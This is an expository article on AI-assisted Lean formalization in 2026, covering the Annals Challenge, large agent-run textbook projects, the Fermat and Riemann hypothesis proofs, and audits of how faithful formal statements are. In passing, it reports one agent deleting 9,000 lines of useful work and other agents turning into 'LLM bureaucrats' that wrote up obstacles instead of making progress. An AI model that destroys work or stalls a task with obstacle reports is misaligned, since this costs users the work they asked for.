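```lean
theorem new_result (OldClaim NewClaim : Prop)
    (known_to_experts : OldClaim)
    (argument : OldClaim → NewClaim) : NewClaim :=
  argument known_to_experts
```

The assumption `known_to_experts` is part of the theorem's statement, where every reader can see it. The proof does not compile without it.

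Buzzard hopes that machines will go through the Langlands program in this way and "ruthlessly flag arguments which are incomplete". He also expects refereeing to become far less painful. He writes that this will show whether his paranoia is justified, so he doesn't claim to know that the literature is wrong. The counterexample that Logos found in July, in a text Buzzard had already read, is a small example of the method working. But a failed formalization doesn't prove there is a gap, since the agents may have missed an argument that an expert could supply.

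### The Annals Challenge

Before a machine can check a recent theorem, someone has to state it in Lean. For this reason, Buzzard posted the Annals Challenge on Xena in August, asking people to add to his team's 50 statements.

Renaissance Philanthropy funds the project. Its *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes the aim as hundreds of statements from top journals, which would expand Lean's libraries and give AI systems clear targets, such as formalizing the proofs. In December, Ilin (2025) asked in *a-dataset-of-modern-formalized-theorem-statements*, a thread in Lean's chat archive, whether the list was public. Buzzard replied that it would be "a bit ridiculous" to publish only ten statements. He said collecting enough might take another year, but it took eight months.

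If the 50 statements cover about a fifth of the journal's papers since 2020, about 200 papers remain. Buzzard calls getting anywhere near all of them a formidable challenge. For instance, a main theorem may mention the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold or cuspidal automorphic representations of a connected reductive group.

Experts disagree about how many definitions Mathlib is missing. Buzzard had repeatedly estimated that the *Annals* papers would need about 1,000 new ones. In February, Commelin (2026) questioned this figure in *O(1000) definitions for Annals* and guessed at least ten times as many. Mathlib had 124,201 definitions at the time. If Buzzard's 1,000 were the same size as those, Mathlib would already be 99% complete, whereas Commelin's intuition was 10% or less. At 10%, Mathlib would be missing about 1.1 million definitions of its usual size, more than 1,000 for each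 one Buzzard counted. Buzzard may therefore be counting the objects that papers mention, while Commelin is counting all the smaller definitions needed to build them.

The challenge seems to have drawn little public response so far, but other people are working on statements of similar difficulty. In November, Buzzard described on Xena a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. It needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, partly because Mathlib doesn't yet have the cycle class map, which the conjecture is about. Specialists have to read those lines because they include no proof of the conjecture, which could have given evidence that the definitions are right. For theorems like these, referees spend much of their effort checking the statement instead of the proof.

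### A proof that nobody reads

Mathematicians also publish proofs so that other people can learn from them. In July, Buzzard told Fortune that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so that you could regenerate the result from the idea. Suppose someone tells you that 131 times 137 is four million. A calculator gives the right answer, 17,947. But you can reject the claim without one, because two odd numbers never have an even product:

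$$(2a + 1)(2b + 1) = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1.$$

This short argument explains the error and applies to every other pair of odd numbers. Claude's 13 million lines are closer to the calculator. They leave no reasonable doubt about the answer, but a reader would struggle to find the ideas in them.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues apply this objection to the Fermat proof. They call the accomplishment impressive but write that the code "probably has little ongoing value". They argue that nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formalization is valuable only for what people can do with it beyond confirming the theorem. They want formal proofs that help mathematicians generalize theorems, connect different fields and find better definitions.

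Their best evidence is the sphere-packing formalization that Math, Inc. produced with AI in February, while a human team was still working on the 8-dimensional case. The team tried to clean up the AI-generated code but found it easier to throw it away and write a good version, still with plenty of help from AI. The same is likely to be true of the much larger Fermat code. The seven also argue that a bad formalization can be worse than none, because it may discourage people from doing the work properly.

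This judgement is compatible with Buzzard's praise in September for the code's robustness, because later proofs could safely rely on the code even if nobody wants to use it.

Anthropic had accepted part of the objection in its announcement, where it wrote that a formal proof should not replace a "human-understandable exposition". It expects authors to publish both together. This answer is sufficient for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the 1995 exposition already explains the argument and Anthropic also published a walk-through. The objection would be much stronger if the Lean code were the only proof. If Wiles had published only a machine-checked file in 1995, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true but would have struggled to extract the methods they later used for other elliptic curves and equations.

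Publishing both a paper and its Lean proof no longer requires a company's resources. *Lean for the working mathematician*, a guest post by Mitchell Taylor (2026) on Buzzard's blog, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify a paper in Lean. Buzzard writes in his introduction that he probably wouldn't have believed this in 2024. A referee who receives both versions can spend less time looking for broken steps, but has to make sure that the theorem in the paper is the one that Lean checked.

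## Formalization as a check on mathematics written by AI

AI systems now produce new proofs faster than people can referee them. In Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard describes checking mathematics written by language models as an "extremely costly human-led process". If an AI system also writes its proof in Lean, Lean's kernel can check every step. People then only need to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

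Anthropic argues that formalization may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with mathematics written by AI. The company also reports that Claude writes Lean while it is still looking for a proof, and uses the unfinished code to test its ideas, much as it would run a numerical experiment. This can expose wrong ideas before a referee sees the proof.

A formal proof doesn't necessarily make mathematicians want to read the result. In October, OpenAI released a batch of AI-written papers and Lean proofs. A mathematician's November post, listed in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026), describes colleagues who were in no rush to read the papers and debated whether they needed to decipher them at all.

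### Other large projects of 2026

In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) used a single coding agent, mostly running ChatGPT 5.2, to formalize a large part of a topology textbook. A script sent the agent the same prompt whenever the agent's screen had not changed for a minute, an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. The prompt pointed to a file of rules that Urban extended as things went wrong. One rule forbids throwing away useful work, because the agent had once deleted 9,000 lines. The proofs are in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant, although Chen and colleagues say they are in Lean.

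Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach when they formalized the combinatorics textbook mentioned earlier. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, they ran about 30,000 short-lived agents on one Git repository. Some wrote statements and others proved them, and two reviewing agents had to approve every change. Only about 12% of the agents finished with an accepted change. When the instructions demanded careful reports of obstacles, some agents became "LLM bureaucrats" that documented why they were stuck instead of making progress.

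This project also gives a rare breakdown of costs. Its agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million, and the output accounts for only $14,000 of the estimated $100,000. If the Fermat run had the same proportions, its $300,000 of output would bring the total to about $2 million at retail prices, putting it above Buzzard's grant instead of below it. Anthropic hasn't published the input figures, so the total remains very uncertain.

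Much the same group then moved on to formalizing 26 textbooks, producing a library called Atlas (Rammal, Patel et al., 2026, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*). Atlas still has gaps. According to SourcePulse's *atlas-lean by facebookresearch*, the agents formalized 71.3% of the target statements and proved 92.7% of the library's declarations. Rammal's slides for a talk also titled *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* add that the agents worked on most books in isolation, so the same results may appear in different books.

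The sphere-packing project shows how much a human start can help. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues had written a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean when Math, Inc.'s system Gauss finished the 8-dimensional case in five days (*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, 2026). According to Math, Inc. (2026), the mathematicians had expected to need six more months with existing tools. One of the company's researchers told Scientific American that Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case from the published paper, without a blueprint. Hariharan and colleagues report that the 8-dimensional code was hard to clean up, partly because Gauss had written some proofs hundreds of lines long and others of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2.

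In Anthropic's three-day experiment on consumer subscriptions, agents formalized Vinogradov's theorem about sums of three primes. Its proof uses the circle method, which turns counting into an integral. For an odd number $N$, let

$$S(\alpha) = \sum_{p \le N} e^{2\pi i p\alpha},$$

where $p$ runs over the primes up to $N$. Multiplying out $S(\alpha)^3$ gives one term for each choice of three primes, so

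$$\int_0^1 S(\alpha)^3\, e^{-2\pi i N\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

is a sum of integrals of $e^{2\pi i(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - N)\alpha}$. Each of these is 1 if the three primes add up to $N$ and 0 otherwise. The whole integral therefore counts the ways of writing $N$ as a sum of three primes. For $N = 9$ it equals 4, from $3 + 3 + 3$ and the three orderings of $2 + 2 + 5$. The hard part is to show that the integral is positive for every large odd $N$. Near fractions with small denominators, one can estimate $S(\alpha)$ accurately, and Vinogradov showed that it is small everywhere else.

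| Project | Lines written | Who did the work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology textbook | 130,000 | 1 agent | 2 weeks | about $100 |
| Combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | 30,000 agents | 1 week | about $100,000 |
| Atlas, 26 textbooks | 500,000 | thousands of agents | not given | not given |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | 60,000 | Gauss, after a human team | 5 days | not given |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | 120,000 | Gauss | 2 weeks | not given |
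| Erdős counterexample | 1.2 million | Sol, guided by one person | 3 weeks | not given |
| Vinogradov's theorem | not given | agents on 3 subscriptions | 3 days | at most about $600 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | dozens of agents | 11 days | about $300,000 for output |

The $600 figure assumes three plans for a full month at $200 each, the price that Chen and colleagues use. The cheap projects ran on flat-rate subscriptions, so the cost column is a poor measure of how much computation each one needed.

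AI systems have also made quick progress in formalizing recent research. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes the 50 statements used in Buzzard's Annals Challenge. By 2 October, seven weeks after he announced the challenge, a system from the company Axiom had formalized proofs of 40 of them.

### New results that came with formal proofs

Every theorem in the table was known before anyone formalized it. Since September, AI systems have also helped settle two famous open problems, and both proofs came with Lean code.

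**Navier–Stokes.** OpenAI fully formalized its results on the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean, according to a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related questions with Levent Alpöge, had Lean-verified proofs of the three results he made public. He held back a fourth because its verification wasn't finished. The post describes this as a new use of Lean, as a time-stamp that lets researchers claim a theorem before they have written an explanation others can follow.

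The kernel checked these proofs, but people still had to compare the statements with the official problem. The comparison matters because small omissions can make the problem easy. Take a fluid whose velocity at the point $(x, y, z)$ is

$$(ax,\ ay,\ -2az), \qquad a = \frac{1}{1 - t}.$$

With a suitable pressure, this satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations. The flow is smooth until time $t = 1$, when the velocity becomes infinite. It doesn't solve the Millennium Prize problem, because the fluid has infinite energy from the start. But if a Lean statement claimed only that some smooth flow breaks down, without requiring finite energy, this example would prove it. The Computational Complexity post doesn't name anyone who compared the statements. One commenter presumed that somebody had done so carefully by then.

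On 20 November, Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release, which consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean code is longer than the Fermat code, which Anthropic had called the largest Lean proof ever constructed.

One day later, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) reports that they had worked through four questions Buzzard published on 12 November.

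1. Is the statement right? Alpöge's code proves the version that was already in Mathlib.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people built it, which takes about 100 GB of memory, and their exported proof files were identical.
3. Does it prove that statement? Comparator and con-leche both compared it with a separate file that imports only Mathlib.
4. Is the reasoning valid? Several independent kernels accepted the 61.6 GB export. Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

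The outside checks of the Fermat proof were much thinner, since Buzzard did the best-documented one alone.

People still had to read Mathlib's definition, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe as part of a larger project:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
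```

The Lean statement means that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the function is undefined and must be given an arbitrary value in Lean.

This is harder to audit than Fermat's Last Theorem, because `riemannZeta` has a complicated definition. But a reader doesn't have to follow that definition. Mathlib proves that the function equals $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at $s = 1$. Only one function has both properties, so any definition that satisfies them is correct.

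Alpöge and Claude also produced a written version of the proof, which runs to more than 250,000 pages, but didn't release it because of its length, according to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but will need a long time to learn why, as Terence Tao and James Maynard have pointed out. The Clay prize rules require formal publication and at least two years of scrutiny. The certification doesn't cover the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions.

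Claude's earlier work showed that at least 67.25% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and the November proof shows that all of them do. Anthropic's September announcement mentions "recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis", which must refer to the earlier result, because the November proof didn't exist yet.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

These problems are unusually well suited to formal checking because many people know exactly what they mean. An ordinary paper may contain dozens of statements that only a few specialists would read closely. If an AI system formalizes one of them incorrectly, the kernel can accept a proof of a different statement.

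In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), Bourigault, Ji and colleagues tested whether Lean could pick the right answer to a mathematics problem. They found that only about 43% of proved statements were faithful, a figure Chen and colleagues cite.

They used 378 problems with short answers. A small language model with 7 billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each, and another model of the same size translated the most common answers into Lean. The system found at least one proof for 28% of the problems, and 314 proved statements in total. Here is one of them, for a problem whose answer is 129 (the theorem's name and proof are made up):

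```lean
theorem answer_is_129 : ∃ n : ℕ, n > 125 ∧ n = 129 :=
  ⟨129, by decide, rfl⟩
```

The theorem is that some number greater than 125 equals 129. This is true, but the conditions of the problem are missing, so the proof is no evidence that 129 is the answer.

A program sorted the 314 statements into categories, and one person then audited a sample.

| Category | Share of proved statements | Faithful in the audit |
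|---|---|---|
| True arithmetic | 40.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Other true statements, like the one above | 33.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Trivial, of the form $X = X$ | 22.9% | none |
| Marked as false by the program | 2.5% | the audited ones were the program's mistakes |

Counting the first and last categories as faithful gives 42.6%. The estimate depends heavily on the twelve examples in the first two rows. If only 80% of the arithmetic statements were faithful, all six in a sample of six would still be faithful about a quarter of the time. Bourigault and colleagues describe the audit as diagnostic. It shows that a small model can produce many worthless proofs, but provides very little evidence about the systems behind the Fermat or Riemann proofs.

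Other audits found higher rates of faithful statements. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), one reviewer judged 36 of 58 statements by the AI system Aristotle to be faithful. In *FormalEvolve* (2026), human reviewers accepted 42 or 43 of 50 statements from each of three methods, after a language model had filtered out the worst. *M2F* (2026) checked every theorem its system was supposed to prove and found nothing to correct. These projects used different texts and standards, so no single error rate describes autoformalization in general.

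People make such mistakes too. The team wrote the 50 *Annals* statements by hand and reviewed them, then used Claude and GPT models to check them for errors before publishing. The models found mistakes in 11 statements. For seven others, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, has had 511 corrections of this kind.

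A wrong definition can do more damage than a wrong theorem, because many proofs may depend on it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) gives an example from a logic textbook. One rule lets you conclude that every $x$ has a property once you have proved it for an arbitrary $y$. The AI's first version omitted the condition that $y$ must be arbitrary, so you could assume that $y$ is even and derive that every number is even. Lean accepted the definition because a bad rule can still be a valid definition. Experts spent about six person-months reviewing the project and rewrote roughly 30% of its main definitions, assumptions and theorems.

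Proving theorems about a definition reveals some of these errors. In the combinatorics project, agents wrote two versions of a complicated map called the Bender–Knuth involution, and both were wrong. Other agents proved lemmas that happened to hold for the wrong versions. When a lemma turned out to be false, they recorded counterexamples but didn't trace the problem back to the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues spot-checked the main statements and definitions of the finished book and warn that some may still be unfaithful.

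### Smaller audits and read-back

Nobody can carefully read hundreds of thousands of AI-written statements. In Prove2Me's public missions, people therefore have to check only the final theorem, the definitions it needs, and the milestones from the source. The person who starts a mission has to confirm each of these individually, and a moderator reviews the mission before it opens. Agents can then add any number of lemmas without an audit, because a badly stated lemma can't make the final theorem false.

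This works less well for a textbook than for Fermat's Last Theorem. A textbook has no single final theorem, and readers may want to use any of its results, so the core has to be much larger.

Reading the core still requires knowledge of Lean, which many specialists lack. Chen and colleagues address this with a step they call read-back. A second agent translates the Lean statement and its definitions into ordinary mathematics without seeing the text they came from. A person then compares the translation with the original text. If the agent could see that text, it might repeat the intended meaning even where the Lean code differs from it.

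Their example is from a problem of Erdős about writing $n!$ as a product of different whole numbers greater than $n$ and at most $M$. For $n = 5$ and $M = 12$ this is possible, because $5! = 120 = 10 \cdot 12$. The numbers left over are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11, and their product is

$$33{,}264 = \frac{12!}{(5!)^2}.$$

In the Lean statement, the first kind of product exists exactly when the second kind does. The read-back shows two details that someone skimming the Lean code could have missed: the statement doesn't require the two sets of numbers to be complementary, and it includes the case $n = 0$. A mathematician can see that neither is a problem, because the leftover numbers always provide the other set and the argument still works for $n = 0$.

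*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) also automates the comparison, using language models as judges. A judge checks whether the Lean statement implies the textbook's and whether the textbook's implies the Lean one. If only the first is true, the Lean version is stronger, which is acceptable. If the first is false, for example because the Lean version has an extra assumption, the judge rejects it. Lean can't do this check because any two true theorems imply each other in ordinary logic, so the judge has to assess whether one follows directly from the other.

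Read-back can also fail if a model recognizes a famous theorem from its name, describes the theorem it expects, and overlooks a strange definition. Removing the names first would reduce this risk. For important results, it seems wise to also prove a few facts that only the right definition would satisfy, as was done for the zeta function.

### Software, and claims without an exact statement

The same method works for computer programs. In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura explains that you can verify a program in Lean if you can express mathematically what you care about. You state what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards, and then prove that the first condition guarantees the second.

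Lean's website gives the example of binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The theorem is that if the list is sorted and the search finds nothing, then the value isn't in the range. An off-by-one error that skipped an element would make this impossible to prove. But a program that always reports finding the value would also satisfy the theorem, which only covers searches that find nothing. A complete specification also has to require that whatever the program finds is the right value. If the user cares about speed or memory, it has to cover those as well.

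An AI system that writes both a program and its specification can get the specification wrong, just as it can misstate a theorem it sets out to prove. This is a bigger problem for many programs than it is in mathematics, because nobody has written down exactly what those programs should do.

Lean can't check a claim that has no exact statement, such as a medical diagnosis. A formal proof about a bridge applies only to the equations used to model it, and engineers still have to find out whether those equations match the real bridge.

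### Where the proofs go

AI-written proofs are often too specialized or too untidy for Mathlib, and they soon stop compiling if nobody updates them. Several archives try to preserve them.

Lean Pool collects finished projects and moves them to new versions of Lean and Mathlib. Its Reservoir page, *lean-pool*, lists 406 projects with almost 14.9 million lines of code, so adding the Fermat code would nearly double the archive's size. Programs check that each project compiles without warnings, contains no `sorry` and uses only the standard axioms. A language model then judges whether the project is suitable and significant. Justin Asher, who audited the Fermat code, founded Lean Pool with Vasily Ilin.

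Tau Ceti is a single connected library written by AI, closer in form to Mathlib. According to Chen and colleagues, it is meant to provide foundations for other work and leaves out recent research results. The Palomar Registry lists projects but doesn't maintain them.

Prove2Me avoids most maintenance by keeping each theorem in the version of Lean and Mathlib it was written for. Nothing breaks when a new version appears, but a proof can't combine theorems from different versions. Lean Pool and Tau Ceti avoid that problem but need constant repairs.

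None of this guarantees that a stored theorem is faithful. Lean Pool accepts projects without the close human review that Mathlib requires, so anyone who wants to cite a theorem from it should first read the statement and the definitions it uses.
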